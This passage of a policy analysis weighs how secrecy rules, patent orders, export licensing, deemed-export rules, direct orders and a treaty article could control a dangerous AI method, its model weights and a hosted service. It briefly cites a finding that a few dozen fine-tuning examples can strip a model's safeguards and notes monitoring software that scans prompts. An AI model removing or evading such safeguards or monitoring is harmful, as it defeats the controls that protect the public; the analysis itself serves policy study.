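If Congress passed a born-secret rule for AI, it would cover the paper from its first draft. The rule would work fairly well against the company and its employees, but it would probably fail against an outsider who had found the same method and was determined to publish, because the government would need to learn of the plan in time and then prove near-certain harm to a judge. The Ninth Circuit thought that, if anything, an explanation in English deserved stronger protection than the code it described. The rule could also make the company guard its weights like other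 government secrets, which would help against theft. But the hosted service would be awkward to run, since every engineer with access to the weights would need a security clearance.

A patent secrecy order could cover an AI company's method if the company applied for a patent, but the company could easily avoid this by keeping the method as a trade secret. The company would also have no reason to send the patent office its model weights.

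Export licensing suits the weights best, as long as they stay private. Few people hold the file, the company can record who copies it, and sending it abroad is much like shipping a machine. But under most current rules, the company could escape control by publishing the weights or the paper. A government could close that gap, as the Commerce Department did for gun files, or require a licence for the manuscript, as the Dutch did, but it still couldn't recall copies that had already been published. A licence that required safeguards would not help much either. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can strip a model's safeguards in minutes. With the hosted service, only prompts and answers cross the border, and existing export law may not cover them.

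If the method were on the control list, the deemed export rule could stop the engineers from explaining it to a Chinese colleague before it was published, but every American in the company could keep improving it. The rule might also prevent the colleague from working directly with the weights, though its exclusion for object code makes this uncertain. It probably wouldn't apply to a foreign customer who only receives the model's answers.

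A direct order like the one of June 2026 works best on a hosted service, because the company can switch it off the same day and anyone can see that it has. The order could also prevent the transfer of private weights. It would not affect a paper that people had already read or a competitor abroad with a similar model.

Only Article VIII would forbid the company to develop the method. Inspectors would probably miss the early experiments, but they might find the method in the training code if the engineers trained the full model on monitored chips. The weights would then be evidence of a breach, but the agreement has no special procedure for recovering them if they had already spread. Access to older models would remain legal, and a sufficiently capable one could work out the forbidden method for a customer. Scher's list includes software that scans prompts and answers for restricted research,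 but inspectors can use it only on chips they know about.
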